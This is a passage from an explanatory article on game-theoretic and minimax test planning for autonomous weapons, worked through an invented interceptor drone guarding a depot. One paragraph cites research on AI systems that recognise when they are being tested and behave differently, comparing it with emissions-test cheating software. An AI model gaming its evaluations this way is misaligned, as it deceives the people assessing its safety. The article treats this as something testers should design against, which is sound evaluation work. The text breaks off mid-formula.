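# Game-theoretic and minimax test planning for autonomous weapons

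## Test plans, games and opponents who adapt

Game-theoretic test planning is a way of choosing a weapon's trials when other people can act on that choice or on the results. A test plan sets the conditions of each trial, the number of repeats and the result that counts as a pass. Most plans use the statistics of experiments. Game-theoretic proposals keep the statistics and add at least one more decision-maker, such as an enemy who looks for the weapon's weak spot or a contractor who wants the weapon to pass. The approach is especially relevant to autonomous weapons because they select and attack targets after activation without further action by a human operator, so there may be no one to catch an enemy's trick at the moment of firing.

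The numbers come from an invented weapon, an interceptor drone that guards an ammunition depot with a small garrison. Its software, the system under test, searches the sky by radar, classifies some objects as attack drones and launches the interceptor at them. A soldier can call off a launch but does not have to approve one.

### Developmental and operational testing

Developmental testing takes place while engineers can still change the design. They fly one target at a time over an instrumented range, at known heights and speeds, to find out where the weapon fails and why. Operational testing comes later. Ordinary troops use a nearly final version of the weapon in conditions like those of war, and testers assess whether the unit can do its job with it. At the depot, a developmental trial might measure how far away the radar can detect a drone flying at a height of 50 metres. An operational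 trial might give the interceptor to the garrison for a week and send mock raids at unannounced times.

Under the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering oversees the developmental testing of autonomous weapons. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees operational standards and approves the operational test plans of the largest programmes. Newer bodies are now moving into this work. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* identifies a small Pentagon office for unmanned systems as the one to watch for developmental testing, and a Joint Task Force Autonomous Warfare for operational testing.

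### What a designed experiment takes for granted

Testers can rarely try every condition many times, so they use designed experiments, a method borrowed from agriculture and industry. They list the factors that might change the result, pick a few levels of each, and spread the trials over the combinations so that they can separate the factors' effects. They also randomise the order of the trials so that they do not mistake a slow drift, such as a radar warming up or a crew improving, for the effect of a factor.

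Take three factors for the depot: light (day or night), wind (calm or strong) and the target's approach (high or low). Two levels of each give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, and three flights in each make 24. Suppose the interceptor stops 15 of the 24 targets. The tester then splits the same 24 flights three ways:

| Factor | Intercepts at one level | Intercepts at the other |
|---|---|---|
| Light | day, 8 of 12 | night, 7 of 12 |
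| Wind | calm, 8 of 12 | strong, 7 of 12 |
| Approach | high, 11 of 12 | low, 4 of 12 |

Every flight contributes to all three comparisons, so this method needs fewer flights than varying one factor at a time would need for the same precision. With many factors, even one flight per combination is too many, so planners run a carefully chosen fraction and cannot separate some joint effects. The data are thin in any case. Four successes in twelve low flights are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 10 to 65 per cent.

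The overall success rate, 15 of 24 or 62.5 per cent, holds only if half of all targets come in low, a condition the table does not show. The tester chose that even split to make the comparison efficient. For light and wind, the tester can correct the split afterwards from the calendar and weather records, because the weapon does not affect either. But the weapon can affect how the enemy approaches. An enemy who learns, by losing drones, that high approaches fail and low ones often succeed will send everything low, and the garrison's success rate will fall to about 4 in 12.

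So the experiment measured the rate in each condition correctly, but the weighting fails. A worse failure can happen when the enemy does something that is not among the tested levels, such as sending a cheap decoy ahead of the real drone, because the table then has no rate to reweight. No design can estimate the effect of a tactic that was not flown, but testers can add decoys as a fourth factor once they have thought of them, and good testers do.

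The test plan also affects where a weapon's weaknesses remain, because engineers fix the faults that trials expose. If testers fly mostly high-altitude targets, the finished weapon will be good against those targets, and its remaining faults will lie in the conditions the plan neglected. An enemy who can guess those conditions can look for weaknesses there.

### The American requirement and its pending revision

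The US Department of Defense requires testing to give sufficient confidence that autonomous weapons will work against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". In game terms, an adaptive adversary is a player who changes tactics in reply to the weapon, and "realistic and practicable" limits the tactics that testers have to consider. The directive's definition of failure covers jamming, spoofing and decoys as well as malfunctions. A modified weapon can also need fresh approval from senior officials if the countermeasures expected against it have changed substantially. The depot interceptor would probably not need that senior review, since the directive exempts supervised defence of staffed installations against sudden or massed attack by equipment. It would still need testing, which is required whatever route a weapon takes through procurement.

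The directive does not specify a method for generating the adversary's countermeasures, deciding how many are enough or turning the results into a number. A programme could meet the clause by having a clever human team play the enemy for a week, or by solving a game mathematically.

The directive's clause about adaptive adversaries may not last in its present form. Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, issued the first version of the directive in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, and the current text dates from 25 January 2023. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump gave the Secretary of War, the administration's name for the Secretary of Defense, 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that. The Office of the Federal Register's *National Security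 Presidential Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026) dates the order to 5 June, so the update was due by 3 September 2026. As of early December 2026, the department does not appear to have released a new text. It may have finished one without publishing it, so people outside the department cannot yet tell whether the clause survives.

The memorandum gives only weak hints, neither ordering the clause removed nor protecting it. The White House wants AI systems to be reliable and robust. It defines reliability as performance without failure under given conditions, and robustness as a maintained level of performance under a variety of circumstances, including some outside the intended ones. Neither definition mentions an opponent. A tester could satisfy both by testing under a wide range of conditions, without ever letting anyone study the weapon and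 then choose among those conditions. If the revised directive adopted these terms and dropped the older phrase, the requirement would be easier to meet with an ordinary designed experiment.

Public debate about the revision has mostly been about other issues. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* discusses the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the Senate's defence bill would put some of the directive's testing rules into law, such as those on reporting incidents and sharing safety-test details with Congress. Michael Horowitz, who was responsible for updating the directive in 2022, told NOTUS he was not very worried, because he trusts the military to put reliability first.

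Practice may change faster than the text. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, the two officials in charge of the department's autonomous-warfare initiative wrote in October 2026 that "Competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems scale". Exercises and combat supply a live opponent, which a designed experiment lacks, but the tester no longer chooses the conditions. The results then cover only the tactics that opponents happened to use, so a weapon vulnerable to the low approach would look excellent if no opponent had found it yet.

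### Matching pennies and the minimax theorem

Game theory has precise terms for this, and matching pennies is the simplest game that requires them. Two players each lay down a coin, heads or tails, at the same moment. If the coins match, the first player (the matcher) wins one penny from the second. If they differ, the matcher loses one penny to the second.

| Matcher's payoff | Opponent: heads | Opponent: tails |
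|---|---|---|
| **Matcher: heads** | +1 | −1 |
| **Matcher: tails** | −1 | +1 |

A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a player. Matching pennies is a zero-sum game because whatever one player gains, the other loses. A pure strategy is a single plan, such as playing heads. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each pure strategy, such as 0.7 to heads and 0.3 to tails. A best response is a strategy that does best against a given strategy of the other player, so the matcher's best response to tails is tails.

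No pair of pure strategies is stable here, since one player would always rather switch. If the matcher plays heads with probability p, the matcher's average payoff is 2p − 1 against heads and 1 − 2p against tails. Unless p = ½, one of these is negative, and an opponent who knows p will choose the side that produces it. At p = ½ both are zero, so the opponent has nothing to exploit. The opponent can likewise hold the matcher to an average of zero by playing heads and tails with equal probability. Zero is therefore the value of the game, the average payoff that each side can guarantee.

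John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies has such a value. Write A for the table of payoffs to the first player, and x and y for the probabilities with which the two players choose their rows and columns. Then

$$\max_x \min_y \; x^{\top} A y \;=\; \min_y \max_x \; x^{\top} A y \;=\; v .$$

On the left side of the equation, the first player chooses a mixed strategy knowing that the opponent will reply in the most damaging way. On the right, the opponent chooses first. By the theorem, both sides equal v, so a player who mixes optimally loses nothing by revealing the probabilities, as long as the outcome of the random draw stays hidden. With pure strategies alone, the two sides can differ, as in matching pennies, where the left is −1 and the right is +1.

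The depot example is a game with the same structure. Suppose the radar can concentrate on either the high sky or the low sky, and was set high for the 24 flights. Suppose also that further trials have established all four interception rates, which we treat as exact for simplicity.

| Interception rate | Enemy flies high | Enemy flies low |
|---|---|---|
| **Radar searches high** | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| **Radar searches low** | 0.5 | 0.8 |

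If the radar searches high with probability p, it stops a fraction 0.5 + 0.4p of high raids and 0.8 − 0.5p of low ones. The two are equal at p = ⅓, where both are about 0.63. That is the value of the game when the enemy wants only to get through. A radar that always searches high stops only 0.3 of raids against the enemy's best response, which is to raid low. Its exploitability, the shortfall from the value, is therefore about 0.33. To play the mixture, the garrison would draw the setting at random each night and keep the draw secret.

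### Going first

In matching pennies, a player who has to announce "heads" in advance loses. But in games that are not zero-sum, a binding announcement can help the player who makes it. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds after seeing it. The game is named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who analysed firms this way in 1934.

Suppose the interceptor has a fault that shows up only at night, and the contractor can repair it or leave it. Night trials would reveal an unrepaired fault, but too late to fix it before delivery. Each cell lists the tester's payoff first and the contractor's second.

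| | Contractor leaves the fault | Contractor repairs it |
|---|---|---|
| **No night trials** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Night trials** | 0, −1 | 2, 0 |

A sound weapon is worth 3 to the tester and a faulty one 1, and night trials reduce the tester's payoff by 1. The contractor saves 1 by leaving the fault but loses 2 if the trials expose it. If the two choose at the same time, the tester does better without night trials whatever the contractor does, getting 1 instead of 0 if the fault is left and 3 instead of 2 if it is fixed. The contractor can work this out, so it leaves the fault, and the tester gets 1.

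If the tester publicly commits to night trials before the contractor decides, the contractor's best response is to repair the fault, and the tester gets 2. The tester does better still by committing to night trials with probability 0.51. The contractor then gets 0.49 − 0.51 = −0.02 on average from leaving the fault and 0 from repairing it, so the contractor repairs it and the tester gets 0.51 × 2 + 0.49 × 3 = 2.49 on average.

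The gain depends on the contractor believing the commitment. Once the contractor has made the repair, the tester would rather cancel the trials for a payoff of 3, and a contractor who expects the cancellation will leave the fault in place. A law, a signed contract or a reputation can hold the tester to the plan. Commitment doesn't help the leader in a zero-sum game, because the minimax mixture already secures the value of the game whether or not the other side knows the mixture.

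### Worst case, equilibrium and average

Planners often use "worst case" and "game-theoretic" interchangeably, and sometimes treat either as a cautious kind of average. The example of the depot's radar shows how much the three can differ.

Calculating an average requires knowing how often each case occurs. If 80 per cent of raids come in high and nothing the garrison does will change that, always searching high stops 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78 of them, compared with 0.56 for always searching low. This is the right calculation for wind and darkness, which do not respond to the garrison's choices, and Bayesian methods extend it to distributions that the planner knows only roughly.

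Worst-case planning requires only a list of possible conditions. Searching high one night in three gives the best guarantee across those conditions, a rate of 0.63. If the radar's setting must be permanent, searching low gives the best guarantee, 0.5. These results are the same whether an enemy or the weather causes the condition.

An equilibrium is a pair of strategies, each a best response to the other, so finding one requires knowing what the opponent wants. When the enemy wants exactly the opposite of what the garrison wants, the minimax theorem makes the equilibrium rate equal to the guaranteed rate, 0.63, which is probably why people confuse the two ideas. The rates can differ when the enemy also cares about its own losses. Suppose a low approach takes an expensive terrain-following drone, whose loss the enemy counts as 0.65 of a successful strike. Against a radar that searches high,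 a low raid is worth 0.7 − 0.65 = 0.05 to the enemy and a high raid 0.1. Against a radar that searches low, the high raid's advantage is larger. The enemy therefore flies high in either case, the garrison searches high, and the interceptor stops 0.9 of raids.

| Idea | What the planner must know | Radar setting | Rate if that knowledge is right | Rate if the enemy flies low anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
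| Average | how often each approach occurs | always high | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Worst case | which approaches are possible | high one night in three | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Equilibrium, with a costly low approach | what the enemy wants and pays | always high | 0.90 | 0.30 |

The last column supports worst-case planning. The column before it shows that if the low approach is not a real threat, the garrison gives up many intercepts by guarding against it. The two camps therefore disagree about how well anyone knows the enemy's costs.

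A single test can need more than one of these calculations. For the 24 flights, it makes sense to average over light and wind within each approach, weighted by the depot's real weather, and then take the lower of the two results, because the enemy chooses the approach. With equal weights for day and night and for calm and strong wind, this gives 4 in 12 for a radar set high, compared with the pooled figure of 15 in 24. However, taking the lowest of several measured rates introduces a bias. With many tactics and only a few flights for each, the lowest rate will often be partly due to bad luck, which makes the weapon look worse than it is.

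## Deciding who the players are and what is at stake

A planner first has to identify the players, because whether to average over a condition or guard against its worst case depends on whether anyone is choosing that condition. In a military test, the other player can be the weather and terrain, the contractor who built the weapon, the weapon's own software, or the enemy, and each creates a different game.

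### Four games

| Game | Players | Moves | Information | Payoffs | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tester against nature | The tester, and conditions such as wind and light | The tester picks conditions to fly in; real use brings its own | The tester may know from records how common each condition is | Only the tester has any: an accurate estimate, less the cost of flights | How well does the weapon do in conditions that nobody chooses? |
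| Tester against contractor | The tester, and the firm selling the weapon | The tester sets the trials and the pass mark; the firm decides what to build, repair and offer for trial | The firm knows more about the weapon, and may know the plan | A sound weapon for the tester, a sale for the firm | How much evidence should change the buyer's mind? |
| Tester against the system | The tester, and the weapon's software | The tester supplies a situation; the software responds in one of several ways | The tester sees responses but seldom their causes | The tester gains by exposing faults; the software may have no aim at all, or one left over from training | Can any response the software might give break a requirement? |
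| Weapon against enemy | The weapon, and an enemy whom the tester plays | The weapon's doctrine; the enemy's tactics | Each side knows the other's options but not the choice made on the night | Interceptions, losses, harm to others | What can the weapon guarantee against someone looking for its weak spot? |

An ordinary designed experiment is a game against nature, which is a player only by convention because the weather, for example, has no goals and doesn't learn from the trials. According to Tate and Sparrow's *Acquisition Challenges of Autonomous Systems* (2018), such an experiment can cover more conditions than anyone could fly only if the tester knows which factors matter, there aren't too many of them, and performance changes smoothly between the tested points. Abrupt changes are acceptable only where the tester already knows about them. Tate and Sparrow doubt that autonomous systems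 will meet all these requirements, because no engineering theory yet predicts such software's behaviour from its design. They want testers to use tools that use results as they come in to guide the search for problems, but in 2018 they found none in the standard toolkit.

A contractor has aims, though they differ from an enemy's. In *On the evidence needed to reach agreed action between adversaries*, Lindley and Singpurwalla study how much experimenting should be done when a manufacturer offers to run an agreed experiment in the hope of changing a consumer's decision. Suppose the army buying the interceptor starts out as if it had seen two interceptions in four flights, and will buy if its estimate of the success rate reaches 0.70. Three interceptions in three flights would raise the estimate to (2 + 3)/(4 + 3) = 0.71, and five in six would raise it to exactly 0.70. A contractor who believes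 the true rate is 0.85 expects to pass the three-flight trial 61 per cent of the time and the six-flight trial 78 per cent of the time. It will offer six flights if the extra chance of a sale is worth more than the cost of three more flights.

The contractor can do this calculation only if it knows the army's rule. *Adversarial Life Testing* (Lindley and Singpurwalla, 1993) explicitly requires this, but lets the two parties start from different beliefs about how reliable the product is. Knowing the rule would also help a contractor that wanted to skimp where nobody will look, a problem studied in inspection games.

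The game against the system arises because software may respond differently to two raids that look identical to the tester. A cautious tester treats each response as if an opponent had picked it and designs trials that will expose a fault whichever way the software responds, so generating tests becomes a game. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) argues that evaluators of advanced AI should allow for a system that recognises a test and behaves differently in it, and that game theory can show which safety arguments still hold in that case. Such behaviour matters even if the system has no intentions. One of the paper's examples is the diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and switched to a cleaner mode.

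The assumption of fixed behaviour matters a great deal for the interceptor. If the software does something dangerous at random on 2 per cent of flights, 40 test flights have a 45 per cent chance of missing it. But if the software has learned to identify targets partly from a transponder that only range drones carry, and is dangerous only when the transponder is absent, even 400 flights against range drones will miss the fault.

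Testers who play the enemy try to win as the enemy would, with the enemy's drones and motives, but their own goal is to assess the weapon accurately. A test team that wants to make the contractor look bad may choose attacks that no real enemy would pay for.

### The interceptor's two firing doctrines

From here on, the running example is the weapon-against-enemy game at the depot. The depot and the numbers are invented. The example ignores the radar setting and assumes that the software can follow either of two firing doctrines. If it fires early, it launches as soon as the radar detects a possible attack drone, which leaves time for a second shot but makes it easy to waste interceptors on decoys. If it fires late, it waits until it can tell a drone from a decoy, and may then have too little time to deal with several drones at once.

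The enemy has three tactics. A direct attack sends one drone straight in, a decoy raid sends cheap imitations ahead of the real drone, and a saturation raid sends many drones together.

| Probability of stopping the raid | Direct attack | Decoys | Saturation | Unweighted average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire early | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Fire late | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.40 |

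Firing early looks better in both summary columns. If the garrison has to choose one doctrine and keep to it, firing early is the right choice, and the enemy will respond with decoys and get through half the time.

The garrison can do better by mixing. Let the software fire early with probability p, with a fresh draw for each raid. Its chance of stopping each kind of raid is then

$$\text{direct: } 0.8 + 0.1p \qquad \text{decoys: } 0.9 - 0.4p \qquad \text{saturation: } 0.4 + 0.4p .$$

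Raising p helps the garrison against saturation but hurts it against decoys. Its success rates against the two are equal when 0.9 − 0.4p = 0.4 + 0.4p, which gives p = 0.625 and a rate of 0.65. A direct attack would fail 86 per cent of the time at that mixture, so the enemy would not choose it. The enemy would switch to saturation if p were lower and to decoys if it were higher, and either would reduce the garrison's success rate below 0.65.

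The enemy can do the same calculation. If it uses decoys with probability q and saturation otherwise, firing early stops a fraction 0.8 − 0.3q of raids and firing late stops 0.4 + 0.5q. Both equal 0.65 at q = 0.5, so the enemy can hold the garrison to 0.65 by choosing each type of raid with equal probability. The garrison can guarantee 0.65 by firing early with probability 5/8, so this is the value of the game. Against an enemy that responds optimally, a garrison that always fires early falls 0.15 short of that value, and one that always fires late falls 0.25 short.

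The guarantee is an average taken before the draw. If the software has drawn "late" and the enemy saturates, the chance is still 0.40, and a commander who expects only one raid may not be reassured by the average. The commander also has to accept a weapon that is deliberately unpredictable.

So far we have treated the six probabilities as known, but the tester must estimate them from 40 flights, which is six or seven per cell if spread evenly. In a cell of seven flights, one extra hit or miss moves the measured rate by 14 percentage points, almost as much as the gap between the 0.50 that early firing guarantees and the 0.65 that the mixture guarantees.

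### Playing the wrong game

A planner who treats the enemy's tactics as a matter of chance, like the weather, and compares unweighted averages makes the same mistake as a tester who pools the high and low flights. The planner picks early firing and forecasts a rate of 0.73, but gets 0.50 when the enemy sends decoys. Weighting the averages by last year's raid records wouldn't fix this, because the enemy chose those tactics in response to the doctrine in use at the time.

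Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, calls treating an opponent's choices as chance the Robinson Crusoe fallacy. Deciding whether to take an umbrella is a problem about probabilities, but deciding whether to speed when the police may be patrolling is a game, because the police are deciding too. A weapon's software can make the same mistake as the planner. *Game Theory for Human–Machine Teaming*, in the Australian Army Journal, points out that most military AI rests on methods for a single decision-maker, so a machine may treat an adversary's change of position as chance and fail to counter it. A test plan that also treats the enemy as chance is unlikely to find that flaw.

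The fallacy can do damage even if the enemy never sees the tester's results. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) describes a case in which an attacker has the resources for only one of two attacks. Both sides know that attack A would succeed with probability 0.3 and attack B with probability 0.6, and that a successful attack would kill a million people if there were no defence. The defender can save 900,000 of them by concentrating on the attack that comes, or 800,000 by protecting partly against both. A conventional analysis predicts B, so the defender concentrates on B.

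That is right if the attacker learns nothing more, since concentrating on B saves an average of 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives and splitting saves 480,000. But an attacker who can find out in advance whether B would work will switch to A the four times in ten that it wouldn't. Concentrating on B still saves 540,000 lives on average, but splitting now saves 576,000. The defender has the same information in both cases, and only the attacker's ability to do research differs.

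The depot's table has the same weakness. The 0.50 for early firing against decoys might be an average over two types of decoy, one that always fools the radar and one that never does. An enemy who could test both types on a captured interceptor would send only the first, so the true entry would be 0.

Brown and Cox also describe a patient attacker who waits for a day when success is likely, which complicates the advice to average over weather. If the interceptor performs badly in icing, and the enemy reads the same forecasts as the garrison and can wait, the enemy can choose to attack in icing, so the tester should treat icing as a tactic.

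The opposite error is guarding against a threat that isn't real. In the radar example, the garrison made fewer intercepts because of it. In a test, it can also make a sound weapon fail its trials because of weather that comes once in ten years and that no enemy could wait for.

The best way to divide a budget also depends on whether the threat is chance or a strategic opponent. *Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) compares ways of dividing a limited defence budget among sites. The best policy against chance puts the money into the priority sites where it has the most effect, while the best policy against a strategic opponent spreads it to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable sites. Neither matches the common practice of allocating in proportion. The model covers the defence of sites, so it doesn't settle how to divide test flights, but a planner who treats a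 strategic enemy as chance should expect to put effort in the wrong places.

Contractors need separate treatment from both nature and the enemy. If testers treat a contractor as nature, they may accept whichever interceptors the firm sends for trial as a fair sample. Treating it as an enemy assumes that it wants the weapon to fail in battle, but the firm wants a sale, and a good weapon usually helps it get one. That assumption can waste flights on testing for sabotage nobody would attempt, and it gives engineers a reason to stop volunteering what they know.

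### Proposals to adjudicate tests as games

Bruce Nagy, an engineer at the US Naval Air Warfare Center in China Lake, California, has proposed using war games to plan tests of military AI. A war game has a blue team, a red team that plays the enemy, and a white cell of umpires who decide the results of the teams' moves. Each team sees only what its sensors and intelligence sources would reveal, while the white cell knows the true state of play. *Using game theory and machine learning to provide white cell automation support* (Nagy, 2022) presents a tool called the Automated White Cell, which would take over part of the umpires' work. It would also advise testers on what types of testing, and how much, they need to evaluate AI and autonomous platforms. The paper's abstract describes the tool's purpose but reports no trial of it.

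*Two Gaps That Need to be Filled in Order to Trust AI* (Nagy, 2022) sets out a fuller, nine-stage plan for an algorithm that would eventually recommend courses of action to commanders. The algorithm first learns from war games, playing both sides and the umpire. It works out each side's best plan with no opponent, then with one, using only what that side believes about the other. As umpire, it replays the moves with each side's true capabilities and searches for equilibria in pure or mixed strategies. It also records which conditions for a mission's success, such as an intact runway or a full fuel depot, each side attacked, and looks for those that players seldom attacked but whose loss would do the most harm.

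In the eighth stage, the algorithm writes scripts for live tests, and the results correct the performance figures used in the war games. Nagy wants three types of script: normal operation, an attack that the product under test can counter, and an attack that it can't counter, to see whether the mission survives anyway. For the interceptor, these might be a direct attack, a decoy raid against late firing, and a saturation raid against late firing.

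The algorithm solves its games with assumed performance figures and corrects them with live tests only afterwards, which is its weak point. Suppose the war-gamers had guessed that early firing stops 0.85 of decoy raids, when the truth is 0.50. Their solution would have the garrison always fire early and the enemy always saturate, and the game's value would be 0.80. Test scripts built around that solution would include few decoy raids, so the flights that could expose the mistake might never happen. Nagy's search for neglected but damaging attacks would help, as long as the algorithm didn't rank damage using the same mistaken figure.

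The evidence for the plan is thin. Nagy argues from past battles, asking whether a trusted algorithm could have changed the outcome at Pearl Harbor or Midway, and cites one prototype as proof that the underlying models can run with little computing power. Neither does much to show that the scripts would find faults that a good human test team would miss. He also recalls Admiral Nimitz's remark that the US Naval War College's games had anticipated everything in the war with Japan except the kamikaze attacks. An algorithm that learns from war games will probably inherit such gaps, although Nagy hopes having it play against itself will reduce them.

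### Choosing the payoffs

Testers naturally count interceptions because trials produce hits and misses, but a saturation raid that gets through may do more damage than a single drone. Suppose it does twice as much, and both sides care about damage. The garrison then wants to minimise the larger of 0.1 + 0.4p for decoys and 2 × (0.6 − 0.4p) for saturation, which are equal at p = 11/12. The best doctrine moves from firing early five times in eight to eleven times in twelve, although the weapon and the test results are the same.

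Adding civilian harm to the garrison's payoffs can change the enemy's equilibrium strategy while leaving the garrison's the same. Suppose early firing adds a 1 per cent chance per raid of shooting down a civilian aircraft, and the planner considers that as bad as 20 successful enemy raids. Every entry for early firing then falls by 0.01 × 20 = 0.20. If the enemy cares only about getting through, it is still indifferent between decoys and saturation only when the garrison fires early with probability 0.625. The garrison therefore fires early as often as before in equilibrium, even though early firing is now worse for it, and the enemy's use of saturation rises from half of all raids to three-quarters. Tsebelis makes the general point that in a game with no stable pair of pure strategies, changing one player's payoffs changes the other player's equilibrium strategy.

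Raising the weight on civilian deaths does not change the doctrine until the weight exceeds 40 enemy successes. Above that, the garrison never fires early and stops only 40% of saturation raids. A planner who wants fewer civilian deaths would do better to limit early firing directly. Allowing it in at most two raids in five lowers the guaranteed interception rate from 65% to 56%, and commanders can debate whether that reduction is acceptable.

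Such a limit resembles what Tate and Sparrow call a negative requirement, a statement of what the system must not do. Armies don't ask a rifle's designers to show that it will never be fired at civilians, because they rely on screening and training soldiers to prevent that. Tate and Sparrow expect that designers of autonomous systems will have to produce convincing evidence that their systems meet such requirements, where the acceptable probability of a violation has several zeros after the decimal point. The depot's 40 flights are far too few for this. Even if none of them endangered a civilian aircraft, the true risk could be as high as about 7 per cent per raid, so evidence for the 1 per cent limit in the example would have to come from simulation, analysis or far more trials.

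Unlike most wars, the interception game is zero-sum. Both sides in a war may want to avoid escalation, and an enemy who hopes to benefit from civilian deaths might time raids to coincide with civilian flights, a tactic missing from the depot's table. *Game Theory for Human–Machine Teaming* treats pure opposition, in which one side wants the worst outcome for the other, as an extreme case.

The enemy's spending alone can break the symmetry, as the costly low approach did in the radar example. Suppose the drones used up in a saturation raid are worth a tenth of a successful strike to the enemy. In equilibrium the garrison then fires early half the time, and the enemy still divides its raids evenly between decoys and saturation. The interception rate is still 0.65, so the garrison gains nothing from the enemy's losses. If the garrison has misjudged how much the enemy values the drones, firing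 early only half the time could lower the rate to 0.60, whereas staying at 0.625 would have secured 0.65 either way. If the drones are worth more than about 0.34 of a successful strike, the enemy abandons saturation and mostly sends single drones, and the equilibrium interception rate rises to 0.82.

Assuming a zero-sum game also makes the computation easier. Li, Meng and colleagues (2022) note in *A Survey of Decision Making in Adversarial Games* that equilibria of two-player zero-sum games can be computed efficiently, while even approximating one is hard in general when the players' payoffs are not exact opposites. The depot's game is small enough to solve by hand in either form, but a realistic one would not be. A planner who uses the zero-sum solution even when the payoffs are not exact opposites keeps the guarantee of 0.65 but gives up the chance of 0.82.

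## Describing the adversary's aims, means and knowledge

The garrison can stop 65 per cent of raids knowing only the enemy's list of tactics. It could stop 82 per cent if it also knew that the enemy could not mount a saturation raid. To gain any of that difference, the planner has to describe the enemy more specifically, and the description may be wrong.

### What the planner has to specify

A game needs an objective for the enemy. If the enemy wants to blow up the ammunition, its payoff is the number of raids that get through. If it wants to exhaust the garrison's stock of interceptors, its payoff is the number of interceptors spent, and it may send decoys every night without ever sending a real drone. The garrison should always fire late against this second enemy, although the interception rates in the table are the same for both.

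The planner also has to list the enemy's feasible tactics, and even a tactic that looks useless can matter. An enemy that can use every tactic never sends a lone drone in a direct attack against the garrison's best mixture. But if the enemy cannot saturate the defence, the direct attack is the only tactic that makes late firing risky. A garrison that always fires late is then sure of 0.80, but a planner who left the direct attack off the list would expect 0.90.

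By the minimax theorem, an enemy whose aims are exactly opposed to the garrison's gains nothing from knowing how often the garrison fires early, but it does gain from knowing the weapon's weak spots. An enemy that knew nothing about them and picked evenly among the three tactics would lose 72 per cent of its raids to the 0.625 mixture. The test plan can also reveal weak spots, so a planner should write down what an outsider could learn by watching the range.

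According to An and Tambe in *Stackelberg Security Games (SSG) Basics and Application Overview*, models usually assume that an attacker knows the defender's randomised strategy perfectly or learns it in a fixed period of surveillance. They call this assumption simplistic, because attackers may act on partial knowledge or decide as they go whether to keep watching.

Skill is how reliably the enemy picks the best tactic, given what it knows. An and Tambe expect careful planning from terrorists, less from poachers, and even less from people who snatch phones on trains. Raids on a depot probably resemble both terrorism and poaching, since military staff plan them carefully but they recur often enough to leave a record that the garrison can learn from.

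### "Realistic and practicable"

The Department of Defense's 2012 directive required autonomous weapons to work against "adaptive adversaries", with no limit on what those adversaries might do. The 2023 text limited this to realistic and practicable countermeasures, but its glossary defines neither adjective. Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the 2012 version, points out in his commentary on the new one (Scharre, 2023, in *NOTEWORTHY*) that the directive's measures now have to "provide sufficient confidence" that the weapon functions as anticipated, rather than "ensure" that it does. He considers this a softer requirement.

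"Practicable" is easier to apply than "realistic". It limits the list to tactics the enemy can use with equipment and crews that it has or could get in time. "Realistic" might mean the same thing, or it might mean that the enemy would want to use the tactic. On the second reading, a planner could delete saturation raids because they look too expensive. That is a judgement about the enemy's aims, and once the tactic is off the list, nobody can see that anyone made it. It seems better to keep every practicable tactic on the list and include its cost in the enemy's payoffs. Reviewers can then ask how high the cost must be before the enemy gives up the tactic (for saturation, about a third of the value of a successful strike) and whether they believe it is that high.

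### Who supplies the threat description

In American programmes, intelligence staff describe the enemy under rules in the Department of Defense's *Acquisition Intelligence* (2020). Their main product for a given weapon is a life-cycle threat report. According to *Validated Online Lifecycle Threat (VOLT)*, a page on the defence procurement reference site AcqNotes, the military service or agency buying the weapon writes the report. The Defense Intelligence Agency validates it for programmes in the top categories, but the service or agency validates it for smaller ones. A programme as modest as the depot interceptor would probably fall into the second group, so the organisation that wants the weapon would also approve the description of the threat it has to defeat.

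*Defense Intelligence* (2016), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, the GAO, found that the Department of Defense had no certification for some of the people who bring threat information into weapon programmes. The 2020 rules make the military services responsible for awarding such credentials.

Two of the rules suit a game-theoretic model. Programmes must plan against the threat expected at least ten years after the weapon first becomes operational, which allows the enemy time to respond to it. They must also track "critical intelligence parameters", features of the threat that would undermine the weapon if they passed a certain threshold. For the interceptor, one such parameter might be the number of drones the enemy can launch at once. If that number passes the threshold, the programme manager must convene a board to decide what to do, and a planner would have to add saturation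 to the game.

The rules for operational tests fit less well. Programmes must validate and accredit their "threat representations" to ensure that they accurately portray the enemy's systems. That requirement would rule out a target drone with the wrong radar signature, but it would not stop a test team from flying an accurate drone in a way no enemy would choose.

### Types, and the leader's problem

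Threat reports often leave a planner with several possible enemies. John Harsanyi showed how to model this uncertainty in three papers of 1967 and 1968. If two players are unsure of each other's payoffs, each has to guess what the other believes, what the other believes about those beliefs, and so on without end. Harsanyi avoided this regress by adding a chance move at the start of the game, which draws each player's type from probabilities that everyone knows. Each player sees only their own type, which includes everything private about them, such as their aims, means and knowledge.

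In the version of the Bayesian Stackelberg game that An and Tambe describe in *Game Theory for Security*, one leader, such as a police force, commits to a mixed strategy against a follower of unknown type. Each type has its own payoffs, and so its own best response to the leader's strategy.

Suppose the garrison chooses doctrine *i* with probability *x<sub>i</sub>*, and the enemy is of type θ with probability *m<sub>θ</sub>* and has the tactics *J<sub>θ</sub>*. Write *R* for the garrison's payoffs and *C* for the enemy's. The garrison solves

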